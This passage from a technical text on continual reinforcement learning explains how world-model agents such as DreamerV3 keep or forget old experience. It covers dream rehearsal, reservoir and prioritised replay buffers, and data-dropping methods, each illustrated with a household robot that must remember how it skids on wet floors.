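In the experiment described earlier, where the predictor kept its knowledge of a puzzle that the policy forgot, Nijjer used DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps. It learned four MiniGrid puzzles in this order:

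1. DoorKey, where it must find a key and unlock a door.
2. SimpleCrossing, where it must find an opening in a wall.
3. LavaGap, where it must pass through a gap in a strip of lava.
4. MultiRoom, where it must cross two connected rooms.

The agent forgot the SimpleCrossing puzzle in all three runs, each with a different random seed, while its returns on the other puzzles ended between about 0.79 and 0.96. The predictor's retention on SimpleCrossing stayed close to 1. The predictor also distinguished success from failure in the failing policy's recent episodes, where it predicted no false rewards.

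Nijjer then tested whether the world model still held enough information to restore the lost skill. He froze the world model and retrained the policy on imagined sequences that began from stored SimpleCrossing states, with no new steps in the real puzzle. One version used the agent's usual reinforcement learning. In the other, the world model scored the imagined sequences, and the policy learned to copy the actions in the highest-scoring quarter of them.

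Reinforcement learning failed with all three seeds after 20,000 updates. One policy reached a return of 0.84 and then fell to 0.38, another dropped to zero and became worse at a different puzzle, and the third never got above 0.57. Imitation succeeded with all three, passing the 0.75 threshold after 2,000 to 7,500 updates. Both versions used the same world model and starting states, so the difference came from how the policy learned from them. Nijjer suggests that over-optimistic value estimates may have disrupted the reinforcement learning, but he did not test this.

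### Practising old tasks in imagination

Dream rehearsal uses this kind of imitation throughout training, before the agent loses a skill. After every 2,000 real steps on a new puzzle, the agent makes 50 updates for each earlier puzzle. For each update, it starts from stored states of the old puzzle, imagines what its current policy would do, scores the results and trains the policy to imitate the best quarter. These updates rehearse the policy. Generating old experience to train the predictor is a separate technique.

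Nijjer compared dream rehearsal with copying actions from the agent's successful real episodes. A run passed if every puzzle ended with a return of at least 0.6.

| Method | Final SimpleCrossing returns, three seeds | Runs that passed all four puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of all past data only | 0.35, 0.51, 0.25 | 0 of 3 |
| Replay plus copying real successes | 0.63, 0.68, 0.74 | 3 of 3 |
| Replay plus dream rehearsal | 0.87, 0.75, 0.83 | 3 of 3 |

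Copying real successes was enough to pass, so much of the benefit seems to come from imitation. Imagination added about 0.13 to the average return on SimpleCrossing, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.24. Dream rehearsal also passed on a chain of eight puzzles with all three seeds.

In an early version of the method, the scoring rule kept adding predicted value after an imagined run had ended, so runs that walked into lava could score well. In LavaGap, these runs made up 10% to 38% of the runs that the policy copied. The corrected rule stops counting at the predicted end and ranks runs that earn a reward above runs that only seem likely to earn one later. The results in the table come from the corrected version.

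These experiments are small and come from a single-author preprint. They measure rewards, values and whether an episode ends, but don't directly measure next-state error. The recovery test suggests that the predictor still modelled SimpleCrossing well enough to teach the skill, though it could have had errors that didn't matter for that puzzle.

The predictor also had the unusual advantage of continuing to train on all its old data. When Nijjer removed this replay and froze the policy after the first puzzle, the policy's retention on that puzzle fell to 0, 0 and 0.07 because the world model's internal states had changed. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) measured prediction errors directly on stored data from earlier simulated tasks. After an agent moved on from a task, the error rose in every baseline except the one with perfect memory. The paper's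 own agent, which learns its model differently, kept nearly the same accuracy.

Even with full replay, wet floors would be a harder test than SimpleCrossing, because they make up a much smaller share of the data. Dream rehearsal also sorts its starting states by training phase, so the household robot would need another way to find the wet-floor states in its recordings.

If the robot's predictor still treats wet tiles as slippery, imagined practice could restore careful driving without breaking any plates. If it has forgotten this, late braking will look successful in imagination, and the robot will practise the behaviour that makes it skid.

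## Keeping and replaying past experience

Engineers can protect the robot's predictor from forgetting skids by continuing to train it on recordings of them. Training again on old situations is called rehearsal. Engineers must choose which transitions to keep once the memory is full and, separately, which stored transitions to train on at each update. If the robot has deleted its recordings of skids, no sampling rule can recover them. If it keeps ten skids among ten million other steps and samples uniformly, it will seldom train on them.

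### Sliding windows and reservoirs

A sliding window is the first-in, first-out queue described earlier, so one with room for $n$ transitions loses any skid after $n$ more steps. Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of the whole history instead:

1. Store the first $n$ transitions.
2. When transition number $t$ arrives, accept it with probability $n/t$ and otherwise discard it.
3. If it is accepted, overwrite a randomly chosen stored transition.

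After $t$ steps, every transition so far has the same probability of being in the buffer:

$$\min\left(1, \frac{n}{t}\right).$$

The newest transition is in the buffer with probability $n/t$ by design. An older one was in the buffer with probability $n/(t-1)$ before the latest step. If it was there, the latest step overwrites it with probability $(n/t)(1/n) = 1/t$, so it survives with probability $(t-1)/t$. The probability that it is still in the buffer is therefore $\frac{n}{t-1} \cdot \frac{t-1}{t} = n/t$.

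Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, get the same result by giving each transition a random number and keeping the $n$ transitions with the highest numbers. They call the aim "global distribution matching", because the stored sample has roughly the same mix of situations as the full history. Reservoir sampling is the usual algorithm for this.

Preserving the mix also preserves the rarity of rare situations. Suppose the robot skids 10 times in 10 million steps and its reservoir holds 100,000 transitions. The expected number of skids in the buffer is

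$$10 \times \frac{100{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.1 .$$

The next table assumes that all ten skids happened in the first 100,000 steps.

| Total steps so far | Skids in sliding window | Expected skids in reservoir | Chance that reservoir holds any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 million | 0 | 1 | 65% |
| 10 million | 0 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 100 million | 0 | 0.01 | about 1% |

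On average, robots with the reservoir would train on skids as often as with the unlimited buffer in the earlier example, about once every 3,900 updates after 10 million steps. But about nine in ten of them would never train on one of these skids again, while most of the others would keep one skid and train on it about every 390 updates. The reservoir would need to hold about 2.6 million transitions, a quarter of the history, to have a 95% chance of keeping at least one skid.

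Many agents store long recordings rather than single steps, so they keep or lose all the events in a recording together. If all ten skids happened in one recording, the robot would have about a 1% chance of keeping all ten and would otherwise keep none.

### Choosing what to keep by surprise, reward or coverage

Other storage rules give some transitions a better chance than others. Isele and Cosgun compared four rules on a simulated car that learned to cross five kinds of road junction in turn, with 10,000 training steps on each. With only a sliding window of 1,000 steps, the car forgot earlier junctions. The researchers then added a long-term buffer and filled it in one of four ways:

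- **Surprise** keeps the steps on which the car's value estimate was most wrong.
- **Reward** keeps the steps followed by the largest total reward or penalty.
- **Distribution matching** keeps a random sample of the history.
- **Coverage** replaces stored steps that have the most close neighbours in the buffer, so that the rest spread over as many different states as possible.

The car still forgot when the surprise or reward rule decided which experiences to keep. Distribution matching and coverage prevented forgetting and performed nearly as well as an unlimited buffer. Isele and Cosgun suggest that surprise fails because it selects experiences the network hasn't learned, whereas preserving a skill requires examples of what the network has learned.

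This may not apply to world models. In the same paper, selecting examples by surprise worked fairly well when a network learned to classify handwritten digits. This may be because a digit's correct label never changes, whereas the target for a value estimate depends on the network's other estimates. A world model's target is the recorded next state, which doesn't change either. For language models, *SuRe* (2025) stores the text sequences to which the model gives the lowest probability, on the grounds that surprising events are probably harder to learn and easier to forget.

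Isele and Cosgun's most relevant test for rare situations used unequal training times. The car practised right turns for 2,000 steps and then a six-lane crossing for 25,000. Coverage kept more right-turn examples than distribution matching did, and the car remained better at right turns with coverage. Right-turn performance varied more between runs with distribution matching, which the researchers attribute to the random selection. But right turns made up 7% of all steps, so they were far more common than the robot's skids.

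Coverage depends on how the agent measures similarity. If the robot compares camera images, a wet tile may look so much like a dry one that the rule treats a skid as a duplicate of an ordinary stop. Comparing the predicted and actual stopping distances would distinguish the two better than comparing images.

### Reservoirs in world-model agents

Kessler and colleagues tested these storage rules on DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. They first used an ordinary sliding window on three grid-world puzzles, with 750,000 steps on each. DreamerV2's average score was 0.72, against 0.03 for CLEAR, an agent without a world model that uses replay to resist forgetting. CLEAR reached 0.64 with ten times as many steps. The window held 2 million of the 2.25 million steps, so DreamerV2 lost little of its old data, and the comparison mainly shows how quickly it learned.

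The next test used four tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon puzzles. Each task lasted a million steps and the buffer held a million steps, so by the end a sliding window held data from only the last task. Reservoir sampling kept examples of all four and consistently reduced forgetting. Kessler and colleagues named this combination Continual-Dreamer. A larger sliding window also prevented forgetting, but it made new tasks harder to learn, and the agent failed to solve the hardest ones.

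Because the reservoir stored whole episodes, old tasks took up a smaller share of it than equal training times would suggest. Once the agent mastered a task, it finished quickly and produced short episodes. When it then started a harder task, each long, unsuccessful episode pushed out several short ones.

Kessler and colleagues also found a case where both reservoir sampling and coverage failed. The agent spent 400,000 steps on one task and then 2.4 million on a second, with a buffer that held 400,000 steps. Although the first task supplied one-seventh of all steps, the agent lost its skill at that task under either rule, much as it did with a sliding window. Coverage kept too few examples of the first task. Coverage therefore doesn't always protect the shorter task, although it did in the earlier driving result.

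These experiments measured only the agent's return, so the predictor may have remembered the first task while the policy forgot it. The old situations were earlier tasks, each with hundreds of thousands of steps, rather than events that were rare throughout training.

### Two buffers instead of one

A reservoir gradually accepts fewer new transitions, which can slow learning about the present. *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo, 2024) therefore splits DreamerV3's memory into a sliding window and a reservoir, in an agent called WMAR. Each buffer holds 262,144 observations, and the agent picks one of the two buffers at random for each batch. The reservoir stores 512 chunks of 512 steps, so that a few long episodes can't fill it.

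Members of the same group published a successor, *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same two buffers. They raised the number of Atari games from four to six, reversed the order of tasks and let the agent return to old games. They also tested six variants of the platform game CoinRun that differ mostly in appearance.

In both papers, a score of 0 matches random play and a score of 1 matches an agent trained on that task alone. Forgetting is the average drop in a task's score after later training, so lower is better. Forward transfer compares scores during training with those of an agent that learns each task separately. The comparison agent, DreamerV3, used the same total memory as a single sliding window. The figures are medians of five runs.

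| Test | Forgetting, two buffers | Forgetting, sliding window | Forward transfer, two buffers | Forward transfer, sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMAR, four Atari games | 0.07 | 0.67 | −0.39 | 1.05 |
| WMAR, four CoinRun variants | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| ARROW, six Atari games | 0.12 | 2.26 | −0.19 | 0.61 |
| ARROW, Atari in reverse order | 0.26 | 0.89 | −0.09 | −0.30 |
| ARROW, six CoinRun variants | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
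| ARROW, CoinRun in reverse order | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

The two buffers reduced forgetting in every row. The largest difference, 0.12 against 2.26, is hard to interpret because a loss greater than 1 is possible only if DreamerV3 had scored far above the reference on at least one task. Alyahya and colleagues note its unusually high scores on Frostbite. The final scores are easier to compare, with ARROW averaging 0.55 over the six games and DreamerV3 averaging −0.03, no better than random play.

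Agents that forgot less didn't always perform better. On CoinRun in the original order, DreamerV3 forgot more than ARROW but had a higher final average, 0.85 against 0.67. In reverse order, ARROW had the higher average, 1.12 against 0.89.

Alyahya and colleagues also varied the reservoir's share of the memory. On the Atari games in their original order, increasing it from 25% to 75% cut forgetting from 0.34 to 0.02, but also lowered forward transfer from −0.09 to −0.47. Most differences between these versions were about as large as the variation between runs, so the experiments don't show which split is best.

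In another test, each agent trained on every game in turn and then went through them all again. Just before the second visit to each game, ARROW had lost 0.08 of its score, compared with 1.12 for DreamerV3. This test is a little closer to the household robot's experience because wet floors also return, but the games all received equal training time.

Neither paper reports the predictor's accuracy on old tasks. Yang and colleagues propose that an accurate world model preserves performance, and Alyahya and colleagues infer from the returns that the model stayed accurate. That is plausible, but the returns can't confirm it. The old situations also weren't rare in the data, since the first game still supplied 12.5% of the training samples by the end of the four-game test. If skids make up one in a million of a robot's steps and it hasn't skidded recently, using a sliding window for half the training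 would reduce their average share of the samples to one in two million.

Both papers acknowledge that the reservoir will eventually lose examples of old tasks if new tasks keep arriving. The agents also needed a reward scale for each Atari game, which the researchers set in advance from separate training runs. The researchers didn't tell the agent which game it was playing, but the reward scales relied on prior information about each game, and a robot in a new house wouldn't have that kind of information.

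### Which stored transitions to train on

Instead of sampling uniformly, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, favour transitions that the world model has trained on least or predicted worst. The priority of transition $i$ is

$$p_i = c\,\beta^{v_i} + \big(|\mathcal{L}_i| + \epsilon\big)^{\alpha},$$

and its chance of selection is $p_i$ divided by the sum of all priorities. Here $v_i$ counts how often the model has trained on the transition, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the model's loss the last time it did. The researchers set $c = 10{,}000$, $\beta = 0.7$, $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$.

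A new transition starts with a priority of 100,000. The first term is 10,000 after one training update, about 400 after ten and about 11 after twenty. If the loss is 100, the second term is about 25, so it becomes the larger of the two after roughly 18 updates. The formula therefore makes the model train several times on each new transition before it concentrates on those it still predicts badly.

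Kauvar and colleagues placed a simulated agent in an empty arena for 500,000 steps and then added a ball. With Curious Replay, the agent began to interact with the ball within 50,000 steps, whereas with uniform sampling it took more than six times as long. The world model also learned to predict the ball faster with Curious Replay. The ball was rare in the buffer at first, so this is good evidence that the method helps a model learn something new from few examples.

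They also tested it in Crafter, a survival game in which the agent must collect resources and make tools. Some situations are rare because they depend on a long series of earlier achievements. The score combines success rates on all achievements.

| DreamerV3 with | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 14.5% |
| Priority by training count only | 16.2% |
| Priority by prediction loss only | 17.3% |
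| Curious Replay, which uses both | 19.4% |

With Curious Replay, the agent trained more often on steps where it held recently discovered resources. In two of the ten runs it made an iron sword, which DreamerV3 with uniform sampling never did. Crafter is closer to the problem of rare situations than a series of games is, but this test measured achievements rather than prediction errors.

The benefit of Curious Replay largely disappeared in environments that didn't change. Over 20 simulated control tasks, DreamerV3's average return was 735 with Curious Replay and 740 without it, while DreamerV2's was 644 with it and 716 without. Curious Replay gave worse results on some tasks in which the agent had to swing up a pole, including one with sparse rewards. The experiences that a model predicts badly, which Curious Replay prioritises, aren't necessarily the ones that matter for the task.

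To test forgetting directly, the researchers removed the ball after a million steps and checked whether the world model's predictions of it got worse. They found no sign of this with either Curious Replay or uniform sampling, but emptying the buffer made the error much larger. The test therefore shows that keeping old data helps prevent forgetting, but not that Curious Replay protects old knowledge better than uniform sampling.

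### Outdated priorities

Curious Replay updates a transition's priority only when the model trains on it. Suppose the robot has trained on a skid many times and last predicted it with a loss of 1, which gives it a priority of about 1. The predictor then forgets wet floors, and its loss on that skid rises to 100. Recomputing the priority would give 25, but it stays at about 1 until the skid enters another batch. Meanwhile, new dry-floor steps arrive with priorities of 100,000, so it may take a long time for the method to replay the skid, which it must do before it can repair the forgetting.

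Kauvar and colleagues saw no harm from outdated priorities in their tests, but suggest occasionally recalculating them for the whole buffer. Kessler and colleagues favoured episodes about which the world model was uncertain, but their agent learned little and forgot a lot. Outdated uncertainty estimates may explain this result, because they calculated the uncertainty only once, before storing each episode.

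Later methods add other ways of selecting old examples for training. Güzel and colleagues combine prediction error with a preference for examples that the model hasn't revisited for a while. *Simulus* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) selects part of each batch by loss and the rest uniformly at random. If half of the batch is selected uniformly, the robot will draw a stored skid at least half as often as under fully uniform sampling, however low the skid's recorded loss.

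Cohen and colleagues also write that Curious Replay lacked robust empirical support and needed extensive tuning. Kauvar and colleagues had reported that it was fairly insensitive to its settings, with every setting they tried beating uniform sampling in the ball test and Crafter. The two accounts are at least partly compatible, because a method can help at many settings and still take work to adapt to a new agent. In Cohen and colleagues' agent, prioritised replay contributed to higher returns on three sets of tasks, but these tests measured how quickly the agent learned, not what it remembered.

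*DreamerV3-XP* (2025) provides more direct evidence about prediction. It ranks trajectories by reconstruction error, value error and return, and reports a consistently lower dynamics loss, the part of the training loss for predicting how states follow one another. Because this loss is an average, it could fall even if predictions in rare situations did not improve.

### The problem of unpredictable noise

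A high prediction error can mean that the model has more to learn, or that the outcome is unpredictable. Suppose the robot often drives past a television. The model can't predict the next image on the screen, so these steps always have a high loss. If replay prioritises steps with high loss, it will keep selecting these, leaving fewer samples of skids that the predictor could learn from.

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes this fault in agents that learn value estimates. Noisy transitions keep receiving high priority even when the estimate is already close to the correct average. Kauvar and colleagues argue that the problem is less serious in their setting, because the model is fitting recorded outcomes in the buffer, which no longer change. Even so, a large network might memorise each recorded television image, which would use up training without improving its predictions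 of the next one.

In another test, a walking robot saw a random background image at every step, and Curious Replay did as well as uniform sampling. But the noise affected every transition, so it probably raised all the losses by similar amounts and changed the transitions' ranking little. Noise confined to some transitions, like the television's, would be a harder test.

A better priority would measure how much the model can still learn. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* prioritises experiences by epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data or training could remove. This outperformed a standard value-learning method on Atari games, but the agents had no world model.

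*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measures how much the prediction error falls after an update. Suppose the television and a forgotten skid both have a loss of 50. If training reduces the loss on the skid to 5 but leaves the loss on new television images at 50, the improvement is 45 for the skid and zero for the television. The paper shows that the expected improvement on unlearnable noise is zero when there is enough data. It uses this measure to reward exploration and does not test it for choosing stored transitions. Choosing transitions this way would also require training on a skid before measuring any improvement, so outdated records would still be a problem.

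### Memory, computing time and privacy

The memory that replay needs depends mainly on what the robot records. ARROW's two buffers hold 524,288 colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, which take up about 6.4 GB at one byte per colour value. A household robot that made ten decisions a second for eight hours a day, and saved one such image per decision, would produce 3.5 GB a day, or 1.3 TB a year. With uncompressed images of 640 by 480 pixels, the yearly total would be about 97 TB. If the robot instead stored only 100 bytes of position, speed and sensor readings per decision, a year would fit into about 11 GB, and storage would be a minor problem.

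Keeping only the rare situations takes little memory, even with images. Ten skids, each with 512 steps of context, need about 63 MB in ARROW's format. It is harder to recognise which recordings to protect. The danger buffer from the previous section does this for accidents, because the agent can detect when one has happened, but many rare situations have no such signal. *Map-based Experience Replay* (2023) saves memory in another way, with a growing network that groups similar states and simulates transitions between them. This could discard the detail that matters if the network groups wet and dry tiles together.

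Replay also takes computing time. Updating on an old transition takes about as much computation as updating on a new one, and each old transition fills a place in the batch that could have gone to a new one. Alyahya and colleagues attribute ARROW's slower learning of new tasks to this displacement. More training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Kauvar and colleagues trained DreamerV2's world model eight times as often with uniform sampling, its Crafter score was 11.0%, compared with 11.7% at the normal rate. With Curious Replay, the same extra training raised the score to 15.7%.

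Choosing what to keep can add further computation. Reservoir sampling needs only a random number for each new item. Kessler and colleagues' coverage rule passes each new trajectory through a neural network and compares the result with 1,000 stored ones. Curious Replay reuses losses that training has already calculated, so it adds little work unless the engineer recalculates priorities for the whole buffer.

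A long-term buffer in a home also raises privacy concerns. The robot's recordings may show people, their possessions and their daily routines. A sliding window of a million steps deletes each recording within days. A reservoir has no time limit, and a recording that is still there after one year has a 50% chance of being there after two. Rules that favour unusual events may preserve the most sensitive scenes, such as a resident falling on the wet floor. Storing sensor readings instead of video reduces the risk. The owner can also delete individual recordings, but this doesn't undo the training already done on them.

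## When old experience misleads and forgetting helps

Replay keeps the robot's old recordings in its training batches, which can do harm. If the predictor is small, staying accurate in situations the robot no longer meets may make it less accurate in the robot's present surroundings. Old recordings can also become misleading. If the robot's tyres wear down, for example, its old recordings show stopping distances that are no longer right. In both cases, an engineer might want the predictor to forget what it learned from the old recordings.

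### Tracking the present surroundings

A learning algorithm converges if its weights settle on fixed values, and tracks if it keeps adjusting them to the latest data. Tracking is useful in a changing world, but Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, argue that it can also outperform convergence in a world that stays the same. In their simplest example, the Black and White problem, an agent wanders at random through a fixed world and predicts whether it will see black or white, and tracking can do better than any converging algorithm. They report the same advantage in a program that learns to play Go.

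Forgetting can help the single-constant predictor described earlier, for which the correct answer is 0 on dry floors and 1 on wet ones. If half of the floors are wet, its best fixed value is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A tracking predictor instead moves its value a tenth of the way towards each new answer. If the robot spends 100 steps on one kind of floor before crossing to the other, tracking reduces the average squared error to about 0.05, and nearly all of the remaining error comes in the first few steps after each crossing. If the floor changes every ten steps, tracking no longer has an advantage.

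The tracker does better because neighbouring steps are alike and one constant can't fit both floors. The two-weight predictor can fit both, so it would gain nothing from tracking. Tracking therefore helps in a fixed world only if the predictor is too small for that world. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argued in 2024 that many learning agents are in this position. According to their big world hypothesis, the world is often so much larger than the agent that the agent can't represent the right action for every situation and must rely on approximations. That is plausible for a model that predicts video of a city, but less so for a robot that needs only two weights to model its wet and dry floors.

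A tracking learner also needs a suitable learning rate. Sutton and colleagues used an algorithm that adapts the learning rate from experience, and it had a large long-term effect on the Black and White problem but only a small one on a comparable problem where the learner converges. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) describes agents that learn more slowly about parts of the environment that appear stable and faster about parts that start to change. But the agent may have no recent data to show whether a rare situation is stable or changing.

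### Training for the current policy

An agent that learns from imagined steps needs accurate predictions for its current policy, because only that policy acts in the imagined sequences. Wang and colleagues found that training on all past policies equally can make those predictions less accurate. In one such agent, MBPO, they measured the predictor's error on steps from every policy so far and on new steps from the current policy alone. On two simulated robots, the error was higher for the current policy. Training the predictor to convergence on all the stored data did not noticeably reduce its error on newly collected steps.

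Their remedy gives more weight to data from policies that behave like the current one. Let $\xi_i$ be the average distance between the action choices of past policy $i$ and those of the current policy in the same states, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The weight of policy $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{1/\xi_i}{\sum_n 1/\xi_n} .$$

For example, three past policies at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 would get about 59%, 29% and 12% of the weight. The current policy is at distance zero from itself, so a separate rule gives it at least as much weight as any other policy. The algorithm then rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

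The next table compares this method's average returns with those of uniform sampling and a simpler rule that reduces each policy's weight as it ages. The simpler rule's results use the best of four decay rates for each task.

| Simulated robot | Uniform sampling | Weight by age | Weight by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
| Walker2d | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

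On Hopper, the agent reached a return of 3,000 after about 30,000 steps, while other agents that learn a model needed almost 60,000. The predictor's one-step error for the current policy also fell, which supports the explanation. The method added at most about an hour of training to runs lasting up to three days.

The same weighting would make the household robot's skids even rarer in training, because only its early, nearly random policies skidded. If those policies lie at a distance of 0.9 from the current one and recent policies at 0.05, each early policy gets one-eighteenth of the weight of a recent one. Wang and colleagues warn that their model may generalise less well and do badly on tasks that depend on exploration. They tested its errors only under the current policy, so we don't know how much accuracy it lost elsewhere.

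### Removing data that spoil the useful predictions

Even correct data can make a limited model worse. Suppose the robot's stopping distance in metres is the square of its speed in metres per second, but its predictor can only fit a straight line. The best line for all speeds from 0 to 1 m/s is wrong by 7 to 8 cm at the robot's usual speeds of 0.4 to 0.6 m/s. A line fitted only to the usual speeds is wrong by less than 1 cm there. At full speed, however, its prediction is 25 cm too short, compared with 17 cm for the line fitted to all speeds.

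*Forgetting to Improve* (Wendl, Englesson and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice for Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. Part of this uncertainty shrinks as the model gets more data about similar inputs. The rest is a noise level that the model assumes is the same for all inputs. If the model has the wrong form, its errors raise the estimated noise level, so a bad fit at high speeds also makes its predictions at low speeds less certain.

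The engineer first chooses a target region $A$, the inputs for which predictions matter. The algorithm then looks for the subset $S'$ of the data that minimises the total predictive variance there:

$$\sum_{x\in A} \sigma^2_{S'}(x) .$$

Testing every subset would take too long, so the algorithm removes one point at a time:

1. For each point, it estimates how much information about the target region its removal would lose, and how much its removal would change the noise level.
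2. It removes the point whose removal promises the largest overall reduction in variance.
3. It estimates the noise level again and repeats, until no removal promises a reduction.

None of these steps requires correct answers from the target region. In four regression tasks, including house prices and stock-market data, the method also made predictions in the region more accurate, although it is designed only to make them more certain. But it made the model worse outside the region. In the stock-market task, the model's uncertainty estimates became too large over the full range of inputs.

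Wendl and colleagues also used the method in an agent that had to balance a pole on a cart. They gave the agent a linear model, which can describe the motion of a nearly upright pole but not that of a falling or hanging one. The target region contained states and actions that might still lead to a better policy. The agent learned to balance the pole by repeatedly removing data that didn't fit, while MBPO, which kept all its data, failed to learn the task.

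This is clear evidence that forgetting can help when a model is too simple for its data. A neural network that can fit both kinds of motion benefits less from forgetting, and it doesn't produce these uncertainty estimates automatically. The agent also discarded many of its failures, which intrinsic fear, described earlier, is designed to keep.

### A change in one part of the environment

After the environment changes, some of an agent's old data are wrong, while others are still its only record of places it no longer visits. The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test measures whether an agent can discount the wrong data and still use the rest. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, use a version with two goals, T1 and T2. A one-way boundary surrounds T1, so an agent that crosses it can't leave.

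In the first phase, the agent starts anywhere and earns 4 at T1 or 2 at T2, so it usually does best to head for T1. In the second phase, the reward at T1 drops to 1 without the agent being told, and the agent trains only from starting points inside the boundary. The test then starts it from points all over the environment. To do well, it must learn the new reward at T1, remember the way to T2, and change its plans in places it hasn't visited since the reward changed.

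A large sliding-window buffer fails because it keeps old records of the higher reward at T1. A small one discards those records sooner, but it also discards the records of T2, so the model forgets the rest of the environment. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues show both problems in DreamerV2 on a simulated arm that reaches for targets. With a large buffer, the model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 instead of 1. With a small buffer, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly but had completely forgotten the reward at T2.

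Their alternative, the LoFo (local forgetting) buffer, deletes old samples only near new ones:

1. Early in training, a neural network learns to place states close together if the agent can get from one to the other in a single step.
2. When a new transition arrives, the buffer finds all stored transitions whose starting states lie within a set distance of the new one.
3. If their number has reached a limit, the buffer deletes the oldest of them.
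4. It then stores the new transition.

Each visit to T1 therefore replaces an old record of T1, while the records of T2 stay. In a task where a weak cart climbs a hill, an agent with this buffer came close to the best possible return after the change. The buffer stored about 30,000 transitions, whereas an agent with a sliding window that held all 4.5 million failed. In a small grid world, agents with the largest sliding windows did well for a short time after the change, while the windows held many new records of T1 and some old records of T2. Their returns fell again as the old T2 records disappeared. A modified buffer also let DreamerV2 and a related agent, PlaNet, pass the test.

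These experiments changed only the rewards. If the dynamics change, the number of steps between two states may change too, and the network that measures this distance would need more training. The network also learned from random behaviour, which may not reach every important state in a larger environment.

For the household robot, what local forgetting deletes would depend on how the robot measures the distance between records. If it counts dry and wet records from the same tiles as neighbours, a few weeks of dry driving will delete the records of skids. If it doesn't, those records will survive, including any that are outdated. Worn tyres, for example, change how the robot stops everywhere at once, but local forgetting removes old records only where the robot has driven since.

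### When the old dynamics return

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use two quantities to decide when an agent should drop old data. One is the size of the change. The other is how well a transition's age shows whether it is stale, meaning that it comes from dynamics that no longer apply. They measure the second by

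$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{a random stale transition is older than a random fresh one}),$$

counting ties as half. A value of 1 means that every stale transition is older than every fresh one, and 0.5 means that age gives no guidance.

The size of the change matters because dropping data also has a cost. Suppose each observation varies with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the change shifts the true value by $M$. Let a buffer of $N$ observations contain a stale share $\rho$, and let its newest $w$ observations contain a stale share $\rho_w$. In a simple model that estimates one number, using only the newest observations reduces the squared error if

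$$(\rho^2-\rho_w^2)M^2 > \sigma^2\left(\frac1w-\frac1N\right).$$

Forgetting old observations helps when the bias it removes would cause more error than having fewer observations does. Suppose a robot has recorded 100 stops, the first 80 on good tyres and the latest 20 on worn ones, and stopping distances have a standard deviation of 20 cm on each set of tyres. Keeping only the latest 20 then helps if wear has changed the average stopping distance by more than 5 cm.

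To test the idea on full agents, the researchers changed the motors of a simulated walking robot that learned with DreamerV3. One agent trained on its whole history and another on only its newest 10,000 transitions. A third used a diverse buffer modelled on WMAR, the two-buffer agent described earlier. The table gives returns after the change, averaged over five runs, with standard errors of at most 40.

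| Change | AUC | Whole history | Newest 10,000 | WMAR-style buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently at half strength | 1.00 | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently disabled | 1.00 | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors alternating between full and half strength | 0.54 | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| None | – | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Dropping old data helped after both permanent changes but hurt when the old dynamics kept returning or when nothing changed. The WMAR-style buffer had the highest average in all three rows with a change, though its lead was tiny in the recurring case, and it lost 120 points when nothing changed. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of change to expect might reasonably choose this buffer.

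Forgetting hurt when the permanent change was smaller. With the motors at 60% strength, the agent that kept only recent data scored 154 points lower than the one with the full history. At 50%, in the same set of runs, it scored 68 points higher. The smaller buffer doesn't explain the benefit, because an agent that kept a random sample of 10,000 transitions from the whole history did worse than the one with the full history after the permanent change. When the change lasted, clearing the buffer once, as the change happened, worked better than always keeping only recent data. But when the old dynamics returned, the agent that had cleared its buffer still scored 175 points lower than the one that kept everything.

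The harm from forgetting was more consistent than the benefit. TD-MPC2, another agent that learns a model, gained only 8 points (standard error 15) from dropping old data after motor damage, but lost 123 points from doing so when the old dynamics returned. Agents in the real world would also have to work out whether a change was permanent or the old dynamics would return. The researchers tried to infer this from how strongly the robot's joints responded to commands. Their method detected the permanent drop to half strength within three episodes in all five runs, but recommended dropping old data in only three of them. Over 24 recorded histories, it picked the better strategy 19 times. It needed the completed recording, so it couldn't have guided the agent during training.

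If the household robot has no moisture sensor, a mopping day is a recurring change of this kind, and a recording's age can then be worse than useless as a sign that it is stale. Suppose the robot's buffer begins with last week's mopping day and contains only dry driving since. When the tiles get wet again, the dry recordings become stale, and every relevant recording is older than all of them. Age then has an AUC of 0 for detecting stale recordings, and a window of recent data excludes the wet-floor recordings that the predictor needs. In the walking-robot experiment, the two kinds of dynamics lasted equally long, whereas wet floors are much rarer than dry ones. These tests also measured returns rather than prediction errors, so for both reasons they give only an indirect estimate of the harm.

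### Weakening old evidence instead of deleting it

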